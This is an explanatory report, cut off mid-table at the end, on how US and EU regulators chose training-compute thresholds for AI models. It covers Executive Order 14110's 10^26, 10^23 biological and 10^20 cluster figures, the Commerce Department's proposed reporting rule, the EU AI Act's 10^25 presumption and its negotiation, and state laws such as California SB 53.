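Ben Buchanan is the official most closely associated with the Biden administration's AI policy. He was a professor at Georgetown University before he joined the White House in 2021, and he became special adviser on AI in June 2023. In an interview a year later, available on Audioboom, he listed the voluntary commitments and the executive order among the administration's achievements. The host of a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, credited him with leading many of the administration's AI policies from the chief of staff's office (CSIS, 2024).

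Buchanan was interested in compute before the order. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, he discussed scaling laws and the small White House team that moved early to restrict chip exports. Officials who had spent a year or more thinking about who could buy AI chips would naturally think of using compute to identify powerful models. That background helps to explain why the order measured operations, but not why it set the threshold at 10^26 rather than, say, 5 × 10^25.

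Buchanan and Matheny had also worked together at a Georgetown research centre, which Matheny founded and where Buchanan directed work on AI and cybersecurity. Matheny held several senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. According to government records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he brought Buchanan into government under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Open Philanthropy had given the research centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

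Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had reported only to Biden and his senior aides. He pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, so shared funding does not show that a donor dictated anyone's views.

The White House hiring records show that Matheny, RAND's president, and Buchanan, the White House's main adviser on AI, knew each other well, which would have made it easy for RAND's proposals to reach the people writing the order. But Matheny left the White House a year before he first used the 10^26 figure in Congress and 16 months before Biden signed the order. The records therefore cannot show whether he later suggested the threshold to Buchanan, or whether Buchanan had any part in choosing it.

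## The order's other two numbers and the reporting rule that was never finished

Executive Order 14110 set two thresholds besides 10^26. Companies had to report on models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training took more than 10^23 operations. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report it. Like the main threshold, both applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own conditions. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

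### The threshold for biological models

Biological sequence data records the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or a protein as a string of letters. Developers can train a model on these strings much as they train a language model on text, often with the same transformer design. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* sorts nearly a hundred such models by task. Some predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence, as AlphaFold 2 does. Others design new proteins, predict how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, or find the stretches of DNA that control genes. General-purpose models learn broad patterns from large collections of sequences, and biologists then fine-tune them for particular tasks. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a later survey, describes a few that predict the properties of pathogens,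 such as how easily a virus spreads.

The order does not explain why these models needed a lower threshold. One likely reason is that 10^26 would have missed all of them. The largest in Epoch AI's dataset had used about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the main threshold. Another likely reason is the danger of biological weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argued in comments to NIST after the order that biological design tools could raise the "ceiling" of harm by helping skilled people create agents more dangerous than natural ones. On biological weapons, the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions only a different danger, that AI could help non-experts obtain them.

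Both reasons support a lower threshold without favouring 10^23 over, say, 10^22 or 10^24. The drafters also chose the number before the government had studied the subject. The order, in AGORA's copy, gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies on how AI, including models trained on biological data, could increase biological risks.

The number does fit with looking ahead to the next generation. Epoch AI found more than a dozen biological models within a factor of ten of the threshold, and estimated that the compute used to train such models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, the successors of a model trained with 10^22 operations would cross the threshold in about a year. But the growth may not have lasted. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov examined more than 360 models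 and found that compute grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed markedly.

### Which biological models exceeded it

One model was already above the threshold when President Biden signed the order. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap had trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. The researchers used 768 A100 chips between 18 January and 30 June 2023. If the chips had been training this model the whole time, they would have averaged about 18% of their top speed, so they were probably idle or used for other work during part of that period.

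The White House had said the order would not cover anything on the market. This model was technically an exception, but an American reporting duty could hardly have reached its Chinese developers.

ESM3, a protein model from 2024, was trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, over ten times the threshold, and its developers believed that no biological model had ever been trained with more, according to Biohub's *ESM3*.

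The word "primarily" in the order left a gap. Galactica-120B, a language model from 2022, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its training data included protein and gene databases. But most of the data was text, so the lower threshold probably did not apply. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from all of the about 7 billion known protein sequences and still fall below the main threshold. Such a model might do as well at biology as a smaller specialised model that its developer had to report.

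### Whether compute suits biology

Heim and Koessler generally favour compute thresholds but were unsure about this one. They thought a threshold for a specialised field makes sense only if more compute reliably makes models in that field more capable and the threshold doesn't cover too many developers.

On capability, Heim and Koessler distinguished tools built for a particular task, such as AlphaFold 2, from language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3. Researchers have published little on scaling laws for the specialised tools, whose abilities depend much more on factors other than compute, such as data quality. A threshold might work better for the language models, but Heim and Koessler found little research on how they scale either. Epoch AI was more confident that protein language models improve with size. For example, xTrimoPGLM-100B did better than Meta's smaller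 ESM2-15B on most standard tests. That is some evidence that compute matters, but a better score on predicting protein structure does not show that a model is more useful for making a weapon.

Specialised biological tools also need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, so many more developers can afford to build them. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $100,000 to $200,000. Universities as well as companies had trained the leading biological models. A threshold at this level therefore lacks one of the main advantages of 10^26, that only very well-funded developers could cross it.

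Most developers in Epoch AI's dataset also let anyone download their models, so they would have had little to report about protecting the weights from theft, one of the subjects the order's reporting requirement covered.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposed different criteria for regulating biological models. Rules would cover models trained with very large amounts of compute on very large amounts of biological data. The paper's example was 10^26 operations, a thousand times the order's biological threshold and far more than ESM3 used. The rules would also cover models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. In practice, this second test would have accounted for nearly all the regulated models, which fits Heim and Koessler's view that data matters more in this field.

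### The threshold for computing clusters

The order's other threshold measured the speed of machines. The owner of a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power if it met three conditions:

- all the machines were in a single data centre;
- network links of more than 100 gigabits per second joined them, either directly or through other machines in the cluster;
- the cluster had a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

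Location and fast links matter because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results. A company with the same number of chips spread over ten cities would have had trouble using them for a single run, and would not have had to report them as a cluster. Heim and Koessler note that the reporting duty depended on having the machines, not on training a model, so it also covered clusters used only to run finished models.

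Simple arithmetic connects the two thresholds, although the order does not include it. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, it takes about 29 days. The table compares this cluster with the ones RAND's witnesses had suggested and the one OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, all at 16-bit precision.

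| Cluster | Top speed (operations per second) | Share of the order's threshold | Time to reach 10^26 at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny's example: 1,000 chips (H100s) | 10^18 | 1% | 8 years |
| GPT-4, as reported: 25,000 A100s | 7.8 × 10^18 | 8% | 1 year |
| Alstott's proposal: 10,000 chips (H100s) | 10^19 | 10% | 9½ months |
| Executive order | 10^20 | 100% | 29 days |

Matheny's and Alstott's thresholds would have covered clusters too small to complete a run of 10^26 operations in a few months, while the order's threshold missed some that were large enough. About 32,000 H100s could finish such a run in 90 days, but together they reach only a third of the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A developer could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report. The government would still have learned about the run from the developer,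 but it could not have relied on a list of clusters to check for runs that developers had not reported.

The figure also depends on the number format used to measure speed. At 16-bit precision, it takes about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20, so the 100,000-chip cluster that SemiAnalysis described would have been just under the threshold. At 8-bit precision, about 50,000 are enough. The order did not specify a format, so a cluster of 60,000 H100s could have been above or below the threshold.

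### What the Commerce Department proposed

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau usually deals with export controls, but it can also survey industries that supply the military, and it used that power here.

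It then proposed a rule to make the reports regular, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September with a month for public comment. A developer or cluster owner above a threshold would have to notify the bureau every quarter of anything it planned to do in the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After that, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that each quarter for the next seven quarters.

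The six-month horizon mattered because training had become so fast. A cluster at the order's threshold could start and finish a run of 10^26 operations between two quarterly deadlines, so reports on past activity alone would often have arrived too late.

| | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
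| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Clusters: speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Clusters: network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Clusters: location | A single data centre | No condition |

Dropping the condition on location would have brought in clusters spread over several buildings, while the higher network speed requirement would have excluded some clusters with slower networks. The words "without sparsity" excluded the higher top speed that chip makers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. The bureau did not say which number format to use, so the owner of 60,000 H100s would still have been unsure whether the rule applied.

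The proposal settled some of the questions about how to count operations that the order had left open. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, as in Epoch AI's estimates. The bureau left out the order's odd definition of a floating-point operation, which counted storing a value as an operation. The proposal's definition of training covered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

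But the order's threshold applied to the total operations used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule's applied to a "training run". Suppose a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning some months later. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, but if these were two separate runs, neither would have crossed the threshold. The bureau did not explain whether companies should add them together.

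It also defined "company" to include universities and research centres, which the order had not done. Few of them could have afforded to train a model with 10^26 operations, but the definition would have mattered more if the bureau had later used it in its survey of biological models.

### Why the bureau kept 10^26

The bureau gave no separate reason for the number. It wrote that it had included the technical conditions from the order, and invited comments on them. It explained at greater length why the government needed reports, but those reasons would apply equally to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were already using AI, so officials wanted to know which American companies could supply advanced models, how reliable the models were and how well the companies protected them. They also wanted to prepare for enemies who might use such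 models to develop weapons.

The bureau comes closest to defending the threshold in a passage on small businesses. American agencies must consider whether a new rule would burden them, and the bureau wrote that the order's threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", citing a list from Epoch AI. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The White House official had made the same two points on the press call eleven months earlier. The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

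The bureau expected more companies to cross the thresholds as AI advanced, but said future updates might limit the increase. This suggests that officials were thinking of raising the number over time, the opposite of what Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to check at least every couple of months whether the thresholds needed changing.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds in its public comment, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar 2024). Heim and Koessler had already partly answered such objections. They agreed that compute is a crude sign of risk, and concluded that it should trigger only light duties, such as reporting, which officials can follow with closer tests. The proposed rule was close to this, since it would not have stopped anyone from training or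 releasing a model. Including a harmless model would mostly have meant extra paperwork. Their answer does not address dangerous models below the threshold, which the government would not have heard about.

### The revocation, and whether anyone reported a model

The rule was still unfinished in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Two months later, President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, after it had been in force for almost 15 months. The Commerce Department had never replaced the temporary thresholds, so 10^26 applied until the order was revoked. The lower biological threshold ended at the same time (Peppin, 2025).

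The Defense Production Act had not changed, so the department could in principle have continued its surveys, but it no longer had instructions to do so. On 23 January, Trump signed a new order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI. The text, reprinted by the trade-law site CustomsMobile, gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reported in June 2026 that his administration had since backed a voluntary approach to the most advanced models.

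No company is publicly known to have reported a model above 10^26 operations under the order. Heim and Koessler wrote that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported reaching that amount. The bureau's September estimate started at zero companies, even though it had sent its survey more than seven months earlier. Some companies did answer the survey, judging by the proposed rule, which would have excused those that had "already submitted complete information" from submitting it again. They may have described runs they were only planning, or models that turned out smaller than expected.

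That no such model has been named publicly is weak evidence that nobody reported one, because the answers were confidential. The Defense Production Act forbids officials from publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

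## The EU AI Act and its 10^25 presumption

The American threshold ended when President Trump revoked the executive order that set it. The European threshold is part of the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the governments of the EU's member states adopted in 2024. Most of the Act regulates uses of AI, such as in hiring or education, and applies no matter how much compute went into a model. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That chapter normally places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

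Those duties go well beyond the American ones and apply at a lower threshold. The order made developers tell the government about any tests they had run, whereas the Act makes them run tests and reduce the risks they find.

### How the presumption works

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Extra duties apply only to models "with systemic risk", roughly a risk that comes with the most capable models and could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale.

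The underlying legal test is what a model can do. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. There is no agreed way to measure this, so Article 51(2) provides a shortcut and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. For a developer, the process works like this:

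1. The developer adds up the compute used to train the model, or the amount it plans to use.
2. If the total is above 10^25, Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. A company that has planned a large run may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends.
3. The developer can include arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". If the Commission finds them too weak, it rejects them and the classification stands.
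4. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack.
5. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date.

Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they are meeting these duties. Heim and Koessler hoped the code would base the strictness of the safety measures on each model's test results, not on compute alone. They also approved of the right to object in step 3, because a model can be trained with a lot of compute without being dangerous.

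The structure resembles that of two earlier EU laws on technology companies. The Digital Services Act has basic rules for all online platforms and stricter ones for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act lets a company argue that it shouldn't count as a "gatekeeper" even if it meets the numerical tests. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* draws both comparisons and suggests that negotiators allowed similar objections in the AI Act because so little was known about the risks specific to very capable models.

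The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute and the types of input and output. A developer can later ask the Commission to reassess the designation, according to JD Supra's *EU Unanimously Approves Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Act*.

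Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act. The Commission writes the amendment, and Parliament and the member states can block it, but they do not have to pass a new law for it to take effect. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

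Samuel Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) argues that "systemic risk" stands in for uncertainty about what general-purpose AI models might do and is not something a regulator can measure. Carey also objects that the Act treats a model as either posing systemic risk or not, although the rest of the Act matches duties to the level of risk. Kutterer finds the definitions circular, since systemic risks are those specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities are defined as whatever the most advanced models have. The presumption gives developers a number they can calculate, but it leaves open which risks they should look for.

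### What counts towards the total

The Act's articles refer to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, includes in this total all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" (*Recital 111*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The American order's text mentioned none of these. A developer that used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and a quarter of that amount for synthetic data would therefore be over the EU threshold before any fine-tuning.

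Heim and Koessler disagreed with counting fine-tuning compute. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and they presume the recital includes fine-tuning for this reason. But fine-tuning compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning helps, and in 2024 it was usually tiny compared with pre-training compute. They also thought the rule impractical, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and other companies often fine-tune it after buying access. The growth of reasoning training has since weakened their argument that fine-tuning compute is small, but not their argument that the rule is impractical.

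Unlike the American order, the Act counts only floating-point operations, so a literal reading of its threshold would exclude a model trained mainly with integer arithmetic. Heim and Koessler recommended the broader word "operations" for this reason.

### The tiers of October 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no compute threshold and hardly mentioned general-purpose models. It regulated AI by its use, on the assumption that most systems did one job. The negotiating positions of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and Parliament did not rely on training compute either. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament adopted its own in June 2023 and wanted duties for all "foundation models", large or small.

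The three institutions then had to agree on a single text in meetings called trilogues. Spain negotiated for the member states because it held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023. On 17 October it shared a paper of possible compromises ahead of a trilogue on 24 October, according to Euractiv's *EU countries headed to tiered approach on foundation models amid broader compromise* (2023).

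The AI company Nyonic (2023) described the paper's three tiers in a public statement. All foundation models would have to meet some transparency requirements. "Very capable" foundation models would have further duties, and computing power would determine which ones qualified. The third tier would cover widely used general-purpose AI systems. Nyonic mistook FLOPS for a speed, as did Kutterer.

People familiar with the talks said the aim was to deal with models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups, according to Gulf News. This is the earliest sign of the European threshold's purpose. Unlike the White House, the Europeans had in mind a product already on the market.

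Google opposed the plan in a position paper that month, calling thresholds based on compute, training data or number of users "unsuitable" (Google, 2023). Google wanted binding rules only for general-purpose AI used in high-risk applications, and a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models.

In early November, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted a reply to the Council's ideas. It proposed four criteria for recognising a "high-impact" model, each with a firm threshold, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. Both sides were now discussing numbers, but the plan to sort models into tiers soon met difficulties.

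### The resistance of France, Germany and Italy

In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could endanger the whole Act. One such company, the French developer Mistral AI, complained loudly about the cost of compliance.

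On 19 November, the Commission tried to break the deadlock with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. The compromise introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risks and applied the tiers to general-purpose AI. Taylor Wessing expected Parliament to resist the weaker text. Kutterer notes that the Commission did not publish the compromise, so it is unclear whether it contained a compute figure.

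France, Germany and Italy were still unconvinced at the end of November. Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models* reported that the member states' ambassadors were due to discuss the issue on 1 December, and that the trilogue everyone hoped would be the last was planned for 6 December.

### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

Spain sent the ambassadors a draft on 28 November, in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It already had most of the final mechanism, including the definition of high-impact capabilities, the two-week deadline and the right to object. But the presumption began at 10^26 FLOP, the same as the American threshold. (The document prints it as "10~26", evidently a slip.)

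The number probably came from the American order, which President Biden had signed 29 days earlier. The best evidence is that the draft and the order both define a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The reference to assignments is odd, and two groups of drafters are unlikely to have come up with it separately.

Kutterer sees another source in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which had used 10^26 as an example in July. That paper may have influenced thinking in Brussels as it did in Washington. But the copied definition is much stronger evidence than the shared number, and it points to the order as the source.

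Eight days later, the number was 10^25. It appears in a leaked draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), whose file name gives the date as 6 December. The negotiators had changed several other things at the same time:

| | Council draft, 28 November | Leaked draft, 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
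| What counts | "Amount of compute" | "Cumulative amount of compute" |
| Market reach | 10,000 business users in the EU also triggers a presumption | No longer a separate presumption |
| Model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | No separate duty | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Changing the threshold | Implementing acts, with more control for member states | Delegated acts |

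On 7 December, Euractiv reported a provisional agreement under which models above 10^25 operations would automatically count as systemic, as quoted in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). Negotiators reached a deal on the whole Act late on Friday 8 December, according to TNW's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023). The figure did not change again before the Act became law.

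No known document from the negotiation gives a reason for 10^25. Spain's note to the ambassadors describes the two numerical tests without explaining either value. The new figure appears without comment in the leaked draft, where the recital on systemic risk discusses weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation but not compute. It is also unclear who proposed the change. The leaked draft includes a comparison with "version 2" of a Commission text, so the figure could have come from the Commission, Spain or Parliament.

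The other changes do suggest an explanation. Both drafts used the same definition of high-impact capabilities, which covered models that *match* the most advanced ones. GPT-4 was the obvious example in late 2023, but the November draft's compute presumption missed it because its estimated training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP was far below 10^26.

This mattered less while there was a second presumption, under which a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU would have qualified regardless of its training compute. Once the negotiators dropped that presumption, no existing model would have qualified automatically at a threshold of 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 brought GPT-4 back in. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 would also have included GPT-4, but only narrowly, and the estimate of its training compute was too uncertain for such a small margin.

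(Traces of the deleted route survive in the law. Heim and Koessler found it unclear what Article 51 means by "an impact equivalent to" high-impact capabilities. In the November draft, "impact" referred to the separate test of market reach. The business-user figure also moved to the annex of designation criteria, according to Kutterer's account of a text that Spain distributed on 7 December.)

The lower number was probably also a concession to Parliament, which had wanted rules for every foundation model. The same draft included concessions on delegated acts, and Spain had warned the ambassadors in November that it might have to make some of these to reach a deal. France, Germany and Italy could accept 10^25 more easily than a lower threshold because it did not yet cover their own companies. Both points are inferences from what each side wanted, and nobody involved has confirmed them on the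 record.

### The other values

Negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range, according to Kutterer, who cites the think tank The Future Society. Training GPT-3 in 2020 had taken about 300 times the lowest figure. Kutterer refers to the "thresholds" of the tiered approach in the plural, so some of the smaller figures may have been meant for a different tier, such as one separating general-purpose models from ordinary ones.

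The Future Society wanted stricter binding rules from 10^24 FLOP upwards, and its argument was mainly about cost. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that following Parliament's version of the rules, the most demanding on offer, would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, developers of models trained with a tenth of the compute in the final threshold could have afforded to comply, though the estimate does not show that their models were dangerous enough to need the rules.

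Two days after the deal, Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), argued in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023) that 10^25 was too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. A threshold of 10^24 would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which he thought already showed systemic risks. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold with a delegated act.

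Hacker recommended a stricter rule for models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove their safety training. He would have banned the open release of "quite highly-performing" models, such as one trained with 10^23 FLOP. By compute alone, that would include a model the size of GPT-3. The final Act does not ban the open release of any model, but its exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk.

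RCG's *AI Act Trilogue*, a position paper from an organisation that advises governments on AI risks, proposed that benchmarking authorities, rather than the law, set the compute threshold for "frontier models". Politicians would not have had to choose a number they could not justify, but developers would not have known from the law itself whether it covered them.

| Who | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
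| Google, October 2023 | None | Opposed compute thresholds |
| RCG | Left to benchmarking authorities | To define frontier models |
| Council of the EU, 28 November 2023 | 10^26 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| Leaked draft, 6 December 2023, and the final Act | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| The Future Society, December 2023 | 10^24 | Stricter binding rules |
| Hacker, 10 December 2023 | 10^24 | Presumption of systemic risk |
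| Hacker, 10 December 2023 | 10^23 | Example of a model that developers should not release openly |

### Why the European number is ten times lower

The European Commission has since explained, in its published answers on general-purpose models, that the 10^25 threshold is a way to "capture the most advanced models", meaning those that match or exceed the best so far. It adds that only a handful of companies make such models and that a training run of this size costs tens of millions. The law professor's list from December 2023 fits this description. So does *What's a FLOP?* (Moloney and Browne, 2024), a guide for data protection officers, which reported an "accepted consensus" that perhaps only GPT-4 and Gemini were in scope.

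The Commission's explanation is good evidence of the threshold's purpose, because it matches the definition the negotiators had used since November. It is less useful for explaining the exact value, because a threshold of 8 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25 would also have captured GPT-4, and the Commission does not claim that danger begins at 10^25.

Heim and Koessler distinguish three places where a regulator could put a compute threshold, based on the largest models of mid-2024. Their distinction is the clearest way to compare the two laws.

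A threshold above the frontier, between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, would cover only models trained with more compute than any yet built. These models are the most likely to have new and unexpected abilities, and the regulator could concentrate on the few developers building them. However, the rules would miss any existing model that turned out to be harmful.

A threshold at the frontier, between 10^25 and 10^26, would also cover the best existing models. Heim and Koessler thought this could be justified because such models already showed early warning signs of dangerous abilities. Some companies had tested their models and reported no serious danger, but a government might want to check those claims and make sure every company ran the tests.

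Hacker and The Future Society wanted a threshold below the frontier, between 10^24 and 10^25. That would leave a wide margin of safety, but it would also mean regulating many models that later prove harmless.

Heim and Koessler put the American order in the first group and the AI Act in the second. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten because the American number is the next power of ten above GPT-4's estimated training compute, and the European number is the next one below. The two governments could have used the same estimate and differed only on whether to include the best model already on sale, without disagreeing about how much compute is dangerous.

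This is two outside researchers' interpretation of the finished laws, and it fits what the White House said at the time better than the European record. In Brussels, the presidency was still proposing the American figure of 10^26 a week before the deal, so the choice of a compute threshold that would cover existing models came late.

Heim and Koessler also thought that the choice of threshold should rest on a judgement about existing models. A regulator should pick 10^25 only after concluding that products like ChatGPT, with their fine-tuning and added tools, need regulation. A regulator that picks 10^26 should believe that no current model has worrying abilities. There is no sign that the European negotiators assessed GPT-4 in this way in the eight days between the two drafts.

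A fixed threshold also falls behind the frontier as models grow. The negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, but the duties did not apply until 2 August 2025, 20 months later. If the compute used for the largest models grew fourfold a year, it would have increased about tenfold in that time, and 10^25 would have been as far below the largest models as 10^24 was when the negotiators made the deal. Heim and Koessler argue that the law requires the Commission to keep up with the frontier, because Article 3(64) refers to "the most advanced" models without fixing a date. Recital 111 calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and says it should change with better algorithms and hardware, but doesn't say whether it should rise or fall.

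### The guidelines of July 2025

The Act set a compute threshold for systemic risk but none for deciding whether a model was general-purpose. The omission mattered because even small developers of general-purpose models have to write documentation and follow copyright rules. The Commission addressed this in guidelines published in July 2025, shortly before those duties began to apply.

The guidelines use 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with more than that counts if it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025). The American threshold for biological models is also 10^23, but the two are unrelated.

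Unlike 10^25, the 10^23 figure came with a derivation, as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. With the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the unofficial figure for GPT-4's training data. Reaching 10^25 would take a hundred times as much text, so the same derivation cannot explain that threshold, although the law firm's summary could be read as saying it does.

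The figure of a billion parameters came from the negotiations. The leaked draft of December 2023 included a proposed recital under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, could count as general. The Commission's staff therefore started from a size that lawmakers had discussed and converted it into compute. They still had to decide how much data is "large", and they revised the resulting compute figure. In a working document from spring 2025, the indicator was 10^22 operations, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. For a model with a billion parameters, that corresponds to about 1.7 trillion tokens.

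The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Without a rule, a business that fine-tuned a large model on its own customer records might have become responsible for it as if it had trained all of it. In the spring draft, a company would become the provider of a modified model only if its changes used more than a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $3 million to $7 million at the chip prices used earlier. The final guidelines keep the one-third fraction but generally apply it to the original model's training compute.

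The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, knew of no modification large enough to bring a company under the systemic-risk duties. It called the limit "forward-looking", much as the White House had described 10^26. A company that crossed the lower limit, for ordinary general-purpose models, would be responsible only for its own changes. It could meet the documentation duty, for example, by adding to the original developer's documentation.

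The AI Office conceded in the same draft that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and said it was looking for alternatives that were reasonably easy to measure. Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought "imperfect" was an understatement. He questioned how the Commission would audit a developer's figures and pointed out that the EU had until then tried to write technology laws that did not depend on any particular technology. He argued that a count of floating-point operations would mean little if developers one day trained models on quantum computers.

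## How 10^26 passed into US state law while federal policy turned to capability tests

The order that set the 10^26 threshold was revoked in January 2025, but California lawmakers had already copied the number into a bill. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws that used it. A federal order that President Trump signed in June 2026 contains no compute figure and instead relies on tests of what a model can do in cybersecurity.

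### Four definitions

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. According to Pozza, Scott and White, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which the legislature finished passing the following March. Illinois followed with SB 315.

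| | Compute threshold | What counts | Cost or revenue test | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (June 2024 version, later vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations | Training; fine-tuning a covered model has its own threshold of 3 × 10^25 | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency sets it from 2027 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | By a new state law, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
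| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | More than 10^26 operations | Original training plus later training or fine-tuning | Same as SB 53 | By a new state law |
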